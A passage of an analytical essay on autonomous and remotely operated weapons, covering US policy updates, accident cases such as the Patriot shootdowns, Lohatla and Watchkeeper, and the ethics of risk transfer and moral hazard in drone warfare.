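The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, so the update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new edition appears to have become public since. People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

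NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. Under the revision, humans now initiate actions, but future systems are expected in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from initiating actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop), where having enough time matters most. The doctrine adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that leaves open what counts as critical.

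Congress may write stricter rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The bill's passage was uncertain when Liang wrote, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite but thought Congress could usefully codify the human role in decisions to use force.

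A fail-safe for manual control won't help an operator who has lost the link, so much of the checking has to happen before and after a mission. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over many uses and change or withdraw the system if it performs badly. The Pentagon seems poorly prepared for it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems in use. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about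 the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

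## Accidents: how they happen and how much harm they do

An accident is harm that neither the user nor an enemy intended. A robot rolling back down a slope onto the soldier unloading it is an accident, but a jammer stranding a supply robot on an open road is not, because the enemy intended it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts only harm to people. By that definition, a drone that crashes into an empty sea has failed without causing an accident. A broader definition that includes such crashes is more useful for prevention, because the next drone with the same fault may crash into a village.

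### Damage potential

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, separates the chance that a machine will fail from the harm it can do before someone corrects it. He calls this potential harm *damage potential*. It depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure lasts. A weapon's damage potential also depends on how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

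Suppose the software in three machines fails to recognise a friendly patrol. The two guns fire one burst every two seconds and carry 40 bursts each. A supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the mistake and stop the gun.

| Machine | What it does | When it stops | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed supply robot | Drives on as if the path were clear | When it hits something | An injury, perhaps a lost load |
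| Supervised gun | Fires at the patrol | After 10 seconds | 5 bursts |
| Unsupervised gun | Fires at the patrol | After 80 seconds, when it is empty | 40 bursts |

The supply robot is the least dangerous even if nobody corrects it for an hour. Supervision prevents 35 of the gun's 40 bursts, but the first five could easily kill most of the patrol. If the control link fails, the gun is no longer supervised.

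A system that rarely fails may still do more harm than one that fails often, if each failure does more damage. Suppose a gun that needs approval for each burst fires at friendly troops on one mission in 100, and its operator stops it after a single burst. Over 1,000 missions, it fires ten bursts at its own side. An unsupervised gun that fails on one mission in 1,000 but then empties its magazine fires 40 bursts at its own side over the same number of missions, four times as many, even though it fails a tenth as often.

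Scharre similarly compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy, an uncrewed aircraft that dives into radars, can spend more than two and a half hours searching for one. If both had the same faulty recognition software, the Harpy would be more likely to come across and attack a friendly or civilian object, though each weapon can hit only one target. An unsupervised drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all.

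A commander can make an autonomous weapon less dangerous without improving its software by limiting its ammunition. An armed robot loaded with only four shots can fire at most four at the wrong target. This limit is more reliable than a boundary on a digital map, which fails if the robot misjudges its location.

### One fault in every machine

A programming mistake affects every robot that runs the same software, whereas a badly fitted track strands only one. Suppose a corps has 100 robots, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, and the corps can manage with a few spares. If the failures all come from a shared flaw that shows itself on one day in 100, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 robots stop at once on that day and none fail on the other 99.

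According to Scharre, eight American F-22 fighters were nearly lost on their first deployment to the Pacific when their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the crossing would affect the software.

Scharre argues that human variety protects armies against this kind of failure, since thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Variety among machines can help too. Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot, so one programming error is unlikely to stop them all. But many of them depend on Starlink, and a fault there could still affect otherwise unrelated models.

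After an accident, a single update can correct every machine that runs the same software, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. The update needs testing, because it can spread a new fault just as quickly.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why serious faults get past careful people. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. A *tightly coupled* system has "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts (quoted by UNIDIR), so trouble in one spreads quickly to the next. Perrow argued that systems with both features will sometimes fail however well people design and run them. He called these failures *normal accidents*, meaning people should expect them even if they are rare.

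The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. Another valve opened to release pressure but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

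A remotely driven supply cart is simple by comparison, and if it stops, its operator can usually take a few minutes to find out why. An air-defence battery fits Perrow's description much better, because its crew has to combine radar tracks, identification signals and rules of engagement in about a minute.

Other researchers, notably a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. They concluded that disciplined organisations can keep failures rare. People in these organisations report small mistakes, train constantly and check one another's work. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem can make the decision, whatever their rank.

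The history of software partly supports both sides. Scharre cites estimates that ordinary programs contain 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. NASA's programmers removed all the errors from the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines, but this took a great deal of labour. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would contain about 2,000 errors even at a rate of 0.1 per 1,000, though most would probably do no harm.

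Perrow's theory does little to help a commander decide whether to use a particular machine, because an inevitable accident could happen next month or in 200 years. A more practical question is whether anyone knew about the fault beforehand and could have corrected it. Someone knew about the fault in two of the best-documented military cases, the Patriot shootdowns and the gun accident at Lohatla.

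### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, and its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The accident developed in six steps:

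1. The Tornado carried an IFF (identification friend or foe) device, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. It passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The likeliest reason was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
2. The crew followed the published procedure for returning to base. The people who wrote the procedure had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.
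3. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, when the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's.
4. The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no answer. It couldn't use the simpler unencrypted mode, which all coalition aircraft had, because nobody had loaded the codes.
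5. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.
6. The symbol on their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice spotting false alarms.

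American investigators put more weight on the Tornado's IFF failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. Automation, design, training and command all contributed to the accident, and correcting any one of several faults might have saved the aircraft.

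In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. This weakens Scharre's argument about human variety, because people who have the same training and rely on the same kind of display can all make the same mistake.

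#### What the Army already knew

The US Army asked its own researchers what had gone wrong in its air-defence branch. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Repeated tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operator training didn't include warnings about it. Crews practised routines when they needed to practise judgement, and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, which predictably led to automation bias. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal to leave to "crews trained to such a limited standard".

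The identification system had a known weakness too. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The failure to fix a known problem fits the view that disciplined organisations can prevent such accidents. Perrow's supporters could reply that large organisations often ignore such warnings, so a realistic theory has to expect them to do so.

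Patriot's automation also did a lot of good. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. A largely automatic system makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but this war had nine such missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of mistaking aircraft for missiles was dangerous. The board recommended giving operators more control.

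### Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the sequence of events to the National Assembly in a statement published as *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When it started again, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 shells along the line of guns in under a second.

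Some early reports, including The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), raised the possibility of a software fault. The official inquiry found a mechanical cause. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. When investigators checked the army's 48 guns of this type, they found sheared pins in ten. Identical hardware can therefore also share a hidden fault, although wear makes it appear at different times in different guns.

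The board and the police cleared both the software and the soldiers. Richard Young, a defence technology expert quoted by Engelbrecht (2008) in *Software acquitted*, was sure there had been negligence. He believed the gun lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc and cut off its power if it moves beyond that arc. The full report might settle this, but the government didn't publish it when it was finished. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* contains an opposition party's demand that a later minister publish it.

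Judging by the published findings, design and maintenance were at fault, and the manufacturer's silence made matters worse. If Young is right, command was also at fault, because somebody allowed live firing without a basic safety device. Automation was not a cause. The burst lasted an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), so no supervisor could have intervened in time. Only a safeguard already in place, such as an end-stop, could have protected the other crews.

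### Watchkeeper and a smaller drone

The British Army bought 54 Watchkeeper surveillance drones from the French company Thales. By 2019, crashes had wrecked five of them, according to Forces News (2019).

In two of these crashes, the drone's computer was wrong about whether it had landed. In October 2014, a Watchkeeper was still approaching the runway near Aberporth in Wales when its computer registered a landing and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. In June 2018, at the same airport, another Watchkeeper touched down beyond its planned point, but its computer failed to register the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the system aborted the landing and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree close to a school, 900 metres beyond where it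 should have landed.

Automation started the 2018 accident, but the pilot may have turned a failed landing into a crash by intervening, since the drone was already climbing and could perhaps have tried to land again. A person who takes over from software needs to know what it is about to do. Someone who sees an aircraft take off again just after landing may reasonably conclude that it is out of control.

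The army lost two more Watchkeepers in the sea within seven weeks in 2017. In February, one was on a test flight to find icy conditions when moisture built up in its airspeed probes. The flight-control system acted on the false readings, and the drone stalled. UAS Vision's *2017 Watchkeeper Crash Report Published* quotes the inquiry's finding that the design "limited its ability to fly safely in cloud and precipitation", a serious problem for an aircraft based in Wales. The March crash happened 20 minutes into a training flight. Investigators blamed a computer failure and said inadequate training contributed, according to the Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*.

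The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reports that after two Watchkeeper drones crashed, the rest of the fleet did not fly for four months. Two crashes can thus lead to the grounding of every machine that shares the design. Richard Felton, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority, said in remarks quoted by Janes that Thales and the Ministry of Defence did not fully understand how Watchkeeper worked and had given its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

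Watchkeeper's pilots were on the ground, so crashes that could have killed an aircrew destroyed only the aircraft. But remote piloting did not protect people near the runway, such as those at the school.

The available evidence suggests that a more recent crash at Aberporth had a simpler cause, an equipment fault unrelated to autonomy, training or command. On 19 March 2025 a Tekever AR3, a small uncrewed aircraft, had been flying for 19 minutes in good weather when it suddenly pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground inside the airport. The airport's fire service put out a small battery fire. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, the manufacturer thought that one of the motors that move the control surfaces had most probably failed. This is hard to confirm because the aircraft recorded the commands it sent to these motors but not how they responded.

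Reports of accidents with ground robots are harder to find, even though Ukraine's ground robots now complete more than 30,000 missions a month. With that many missions, some robots have probably injured the soldiers who load, repair or ride on them. The official mission count wouldn't show these injuries, because a mission in which a robot injures someone and then delivers its load still counts as a success.

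### People also kill by mistake

Any case against these machines has to allow for the mistakes people make without them. On 23 March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the attack to poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting. Investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately given the information they had. An American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery during the war after mistaking it for an enemy one. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths.

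Human error and machine error are impossible to separate in many accidents. In December 2024, during a Houthi attack, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that it had misidentified as an anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the cascading problems behind the mistake. The ship had a full crew, but they too relied on sensors and software to identify what was in the sky.

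The available figures don't show whether people or machines make more fatal mistakes. The Gulf War figure is a share of American deaths, so it would have been lower if Iraqi forces had killed more Americans, even with the same number of friendly-fire deaths. The Patriot figures come from a single war, and they give very different error rates depending on what the two shootdowns are divided by.

| Two shootdowns divided by | Number | Rate |
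|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft | 2 million (assumed) | 1 in a million |

Hawley reports the first rate, which the Army considered unacceptable. The third comes from the Defense Science Board's estimate that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. A pilot would care most about the risk on each flight, while a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire automatically would care more about the 18%. But the 18% is based on only 11 engagements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

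Civilian-harm figures have the same weakness. The school at Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit within a day. Nobody has published how many of the other targets were also mistakes, so these figures don't give an error rate. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender applies to names on a list and doesn't show how many strikes killed the wrong person.

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task under the same conditions. Researchers could play the same recordings of aircraft and missiles to an automated battery and to a crew that decides for itself, with the same time limit, the same broken identification friend or foe (IFF) sets and the same proportion of friendly aircraft. They would have to count missiles that got through as well as friendly aircraft shot down, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing.

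The harm also depends on the number of decisions, and machines can make many more than people can. A team that makes 20 targeting decisions an hour and gets 1% wrong makes one mistake every five hours. Software that makes 1,000 an hour and gets 0.1% wrong makes one mistake every hour, which is five times as many even though its error rate is a tenth of the team's. If the army would not otherwise have made the extra decisions, the mistakes in them are new harm.

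Fear is one cause of human error, and distance may reduce that fear without any AI. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and firing at once was a natural response. If they had controlled the battery from many kilometres away, waiting would have risked the equipment but not their lives, and it would probably have saved the Tornado. The decision would still have been hard, because the battery was there to protect ground troops from missile attack, and waiting would have left those troops more exposed if the missile had been real.

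## Who bears the risk instead: duty, civilians and the decision to use force

Moving a Patriot crew away from its battery would protect the crew but not the ground troops the battery defends. Distance often changes both how many people are in danger and who they are. This raises the questions of when commanders have a duty to use a machine to protect their own side and what they owe everyone else.

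### A duty to use the machine

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces have a moral duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. He based this on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. Applied to uncrewed systems in general, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

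1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that achieves nothing more than a safer method would.
2. Uncrewed systems can do some justified tasks as well as people can, without that risk.
3. Commanders therefore have a duty to use uncrewed systems for those tasks.

The duty to spare soldiers needless risk is hard to reject. A soldier ordered to walk up to a suspect car when a robot could do the same job is entitled to ask why. But the duty applies only if the task is justified and the safer method is not unjust and does not make the world worse. Strawser said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* (2012) that armies should use drones to protect their people if the cause is just, but that actual drone bombing tended not to be ethical.

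Nearly all of the safety dispute is about whether the machine does the task as well as a person. Jamming, slow supervisors and detectors that miss mines are all reasons to think it doesn't. Someone who fully accepts the principle can therefore still refuse to use a particular robot.

The argument also supports remote control more than it supports AI. Strawser defended weapons with a person in or on the loop and rejected those that leave people out. To extend the duty he describes to autonomous systems, a commander would have to show that the software protects someone whom remote control leaves in danger, such as the crew that would otherwise fetch a stranded robot.

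The principle doesn't specify how many failed deliveries are worth accepting to avoid a casualty, which matters in practice because real robots are rarely exactly as good as the soldiers they replace. Suppose soldiers get water to a trench on 95 runs out of 100 and a robot does so on 90. The soldiers' risk achieves five more deliveries, so the principle doesn't forbid sending them. But if two soldiers go on each run and each has a 2% chance of being hit, there would be about four casualties over the 100 runs. Few commanders would accept that for five more deliveries of water, though they might for blood or the last anti-tank missiles.

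### A mine, a trench and a house

The duty to send a machine instead of a person is clearest in mine clearance. A remotely driven digger can detonate a mine in an empty field, so sending a deminer to do it by hand would be indefensible unless the machine can't cope with the ground. But the duty covers only the work that the machine does as well as a person, so it doesn't extend to declaring land safe with a detector that misses a third of the mines.

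When a robot carries water to a trench, soldiers on the same side depend on it. On a quiet road, the robot may be reliable enough for the duty to send it instead of people to apply. Under jamming, the duty applies only if the commander can send enough spare robots and abandon the ones that fail. If the soldiers in the trench run out of water, he has moved the danger from the carriers to them.

In the third case, a patrol takes fire from a house where a family may be sheltering. The philosopher Jeff McMahan cites a similar example from Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, in which soldiers take fire from a rooftop. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers should try to get closer, so that they can find out who is inside or aim only at the fighters, rather than pull back and call for artillery that may destroy the building.

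A soldier who accepts danger to himself can wait outside a door and listen, and he may hear a child inside. But he is also frightened, and if something moves he may shoot first, because wrongly holding fire could get him killed.

Sending a robot into a building could make things worse for a family inside. With none of his own people at risk, the commander has less reason to hesitate before sending it in, and he may send it in to shoot. The operator sees a dark room through one camera and may mistake anyone there for a fighter. Even a robot built for protective work can be used as a weapon. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of plastic explosive to a remotely driven bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a barricaded gunman. They had a strong case for doing so, because he had already killed five officers.

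The same robot could also make the family safer. If someone shoots at it, the army loses about $30,000, so the operator can wait until she knows who is in the room. She can use a loudspeaker to tell the family to leave and the fighters to surrender. Unlike a soldier, a robot has no life of its own to defend, so an army could allow it to fire only when a person is in danger. With that rule and a decent camera, I would expect a robot to be safer for the family than a frightened soldier.

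Harm to civilians during a search depends more on the orders, the camera and the time available than on the robot itself. To find out whether robots reduce or increase that harm, an army could record how many civilians are hurt per search, with and without robots. It would also have to record the number of searches, because a commander who risks no soldiers may attack houses he would otherwise leave alone.

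### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, an army may cause civilian deaths if it doesn't intend them and they are proportionate to the military gain. Walzer thinks this is too permissive. As Olsthoorn explains, Walzer's version also requires soldiers to try to reduce civilian deaths and to accept some extra danger to themselves in doing so.

Others put soldiers first. McMahan describes a position called the priority of combatants, which permits soldiers to impose risks on enemy or neutral civilians if the alternative is a greater risk to themselves. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) includes a related complaint that always subordinating soldiers' lives to the mission and to civilians denies soldiers their right to life.

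Armed drones complicate this dispute because they may protect both groups. The table gives invented numbers for 100 attacks on the same targets.

| Method | Aircrew killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft at high altitude | 0 | 30 |
| Crewed aircraft at low altitude | 3 | 15 |
| Drone at low altitude | 0 | 10 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |

Flying high might save three aircrew but kill 15 more civilians. NATO faced this kind of choice over Kosovo in 1999, when its bombing killed about 500 civilians and it lost nobody in combat. The military ethicist Martin Cook, whom Olsthoorn quotes, thought that flying lower would have made the bombing more precise but put aircrew in more danger.

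A drone removes that trade-off if it can fly low and watch for longer. Using crewed aircraft instead would then lead to the deaths of three aircrew and five more civilians, and Olsthoorn doubts that anyone should accept this merely to prove their valour. But he also points out that governments use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft. In those cases the alternative is no attack, and the drone adds ten civilian deaths. Whether those deaths are justified depends on what the targets would have done if left alone, which the table doesn't cover.

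Drones may also be less precise than their supporters think, and the evidence is poor. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, cites two counts from the same think tank of civilians killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan in 2008. One is 28 and the other 175, which is about 0.8 or 4.9 civilian deaths per strike when averaged over that year's 36 strikes.

### Risk transfer

The sociologist Martin Shaw argued that moving danger onto civilians had become a feature of Western warfare. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), he called this new type of warfare "risk-transfer war" and associated it with a "militarism of small massacres". He accepted that it came closer to the standards of just war than the deliberate bombing of cities had, but objected that Western forces protected themselves by endangering civilians in the war zone.

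Much of that danger doesn't appear in counts of people killed by bombs. E-International Relations' *The Legitimacy of War Today* puts direct civilian casualties in the 1991 Gulf War as low as 3,000, but estimates that 100,000 or more people may have died indirectly. Some died of disease after American bombing destroyed infrastructure, and others when the Iraqi government crushed Shi'ite and Kurdish revolts. The coalition is more directly responsible for the deaths from disease than for those from the repression, so adding the two together overstates the risk transferred to civilians.

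Yagil Levy, in *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, objects that Shaw treats aversion to casualties as more fixed than it is. The value an army places on its soldiers' lives relative to civilians' lives can change, sometimes during a single deployment. If so, risk transfer is a policy that governments can reverse, and safer equipment doesn't make it inevitable.

Protecting a soldier also counts as risk transfer only if someone else's danger rises. A supply robot that replaces two carriers on an empty road leaves civilians about as safe as before. A robot that lets an army demolish a street from a distance, when soldiers would otherwise have searched the houses, clearly does transfer risk.

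Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that the crucial question, even for autonomous weapons, is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some could do so. This is a better test than whether a weapon protects its user, but applying it requires information that armies rarely publish: who became safer, who became less safe, and whether the second group gained anything. Civilians in an occupied town might accept some danger from an attack that could free them, but villagers in a country that isn't at war have much less reason to accept it.

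### Danger at the controls

Robots also shift danger within an army. A soldier who leaves the trench to operate them becomes a more valuable target, because killing her can stop several machines. If she works from the cellar of a village house, a strike on her may also kill civilians living nearby.

The crews of large American drones can work from another continent. Gross cites an estimate that a Predator or Reaper needs about 30 people to operate it and another 80 to analyse the information it collects. Insurgents could rarely reach these crews, but an enemy state with long-range missiles might. Military drone crews and their bases are lawful targets in war, so people who live beside those bases could be in danger too.

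Distance doesn't remove psychological harm either. Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, lasting distress at having done or witnessed something that violates their moral beliefs. He cites research by Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, who found that a Reaper drone crew may be more emotionally involved than the crew of a fast jet passing low over the same fighters. This involvement may harm the crew, but it may also benefit the people below if it makes the crew more careful.

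An opponent who can't reach the crews may attack someone easier to reach. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from victims' families, though he had every reason to exaggerate. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke asks whether replacing soldiers with machines makes conflict "costless" or whether the logic of war still requires human sacrifice. If destroying robots puts little pressure on a government, its enemies may attack its civilians instead.

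### Killing without risk

Some critics object to riskless killing even when no civilian is harmed. Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that opposing soldiers may kill each other, even if neither has done anything personally wrong, because each threatens the other and so acts in self-defence. If one side can kill without any danger to itself, that justification disappears.

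In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Paul Kahn argued that without mutual risk, warfare must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the use of force. A soldier can normally shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, but a police officer is supposed to arrest a suspect if possible and to kill only to stop a serious threat.

Armies have always tried to fight at an advantage, and nobody thinks an archer or artillery crew must stand within reach of the enemy. Kaempf accepts that wars have probably never been perfectly symmetrical and is concerned with extreme cases such as Kosovo. The more basic problem with his argument is that people may kill to defend others as well as themselves. A fighter about to shell a town threatens its residents even if he can't harm the drone pilot watching him. Policing doesn't depend on mutual risk either, since a police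 marksman on a distant roof may be in no danger.

Putting the attacker at greater risk wouldn't help the person killed. Kahn's conclusion is more persuasive when the target poses no present threat and the attacker has plenty of time. A government that kills a suspect in a country where it isn't fighting a war should have to explain why it couldn't arrest him. Kahn's objection is weak on the Ukrainian front, where infantry depend on drone pilots and the enemy targets the pilots too.

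### Does safety make leaders readier to fight?

Economists call the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences *moral hazard*. In war, the worry is that leaders will use force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. Sháněl (2026), in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, argues that governments face some accountability when coffins return home, and that robots could weaken it. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, adds that low risk tempts governments to relax their rules as well as to strike more often, and thinks the United States did so.

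Sháněl accepts robots for carrying supplies and disposing of explosives, but criticizes armed ones. That distinction makes sense for questions of responsibility, but it doesn't avoid moral hazard. If fewer military deaths make war easier to sustain, a supply robot that saves ten soldiers has the same political effect as an armed robot that saves as many.

According to *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post critical of Strawser, he accepted that drones might make unjust wars more likely, but replied that such predictions were too uncertain to justify exposing soldiers to unnecessary risk now. The blogger answers that this assumes a country would fight the same wars whatever weapons it had.

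Both points can be right, because they concern different decisions. An officer with a justified mission shouldn't send a soldier into danger just to make the government more cautious about future wars. But a parliament deciding whether to buy armed drones has to consider what later governments will do with them, and it can attach conditions, such as requiring a vote before any use abroad.

The American drone campaign in Pakistan shows how hard the effect is to measure. Gross reports ten strikes from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, then 73 in 2011, 48 in 2012 and 27 in 2013. The rise looks like moral hazard, and sending crewed bombers that often would have been politically much harder. But the United States still had its drones when the strikes declined, so their availability can't explain the decline. Drones made the campaign possible, while policy and circumstances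 determined its size.

Leaders can also underestimate a war's eventual casualties when few soldiers die at the start. Kaempf reports that 40 American soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, only eight of them in combat. By August 2012 the total was 1,961.

#### What surveys can show

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to test Americans' attitudes. In such experiments, people read about a possible military operation, and researchers randomly vary details such as the weapon, so any systematic difference in support should come from those details. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for using force.

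How much drones appear to raise public support for an operation depends on what they are compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of people support an operation by ground troops, 57% support it with crewed aircraft and 60% support it with drones. Support is 15 points higher with drones than with troops, but 12 of those points come from using aircraft instead of troops, which suggests a shorter and smaller commitment, and only three come from removing the pilot.

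Surveys of the public also don't measure how leaders decide, which is where moral hazard would arise. A president may overestimate how much the public cares about casualties, or may ignore public opinion. Governments often use drones in secret, so the public cannot object beforehand.

#### When someone shoots down the drone

Using force more often is different from escalating further. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* points out that uncrewed aircraft change the signals countries send in a crisis, because a country can threaten violence without exposing its own people. A rival may therefore take the threat less seriously, and may feel freer to shoot the aircraft down.

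In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which a rival shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. They responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone, a pattern he called "remote-controlled restraint". He also checked the result with a survey experiment, which was sensible because a wargame gives only one outcome per team. In a real crisis, grieving families and an angry legislature would probably widen the gap between the two responses.

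Two real incidents fit his finding. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and two days later American aircraft bombed the militia that Washington blamed. The incidents differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

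Restraint after each loss can still go with more retaliation overall if drones fly much more often. These numbers are invented.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missions near a rival's border each year | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that the rival shoots one down, per mission | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that a loss leads to retaliation | 50% | 5% |
| Expected retaliations per year | 0.10 | 0.30 |

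A lost drone is a tenth as likely as a lost crew to cause retaliation, yet the drones lead to three times as many retaliations. They would lead to fewer retaliations than crewed aircraft if they flew fewer than about 67 missions a year. Lin-Greenberg's experiment is evidence about the chance that a loss leads to retaliation, but it can't show how many more missions a government will fly, which is what the moral hazard objection is about.

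#### A country under attack

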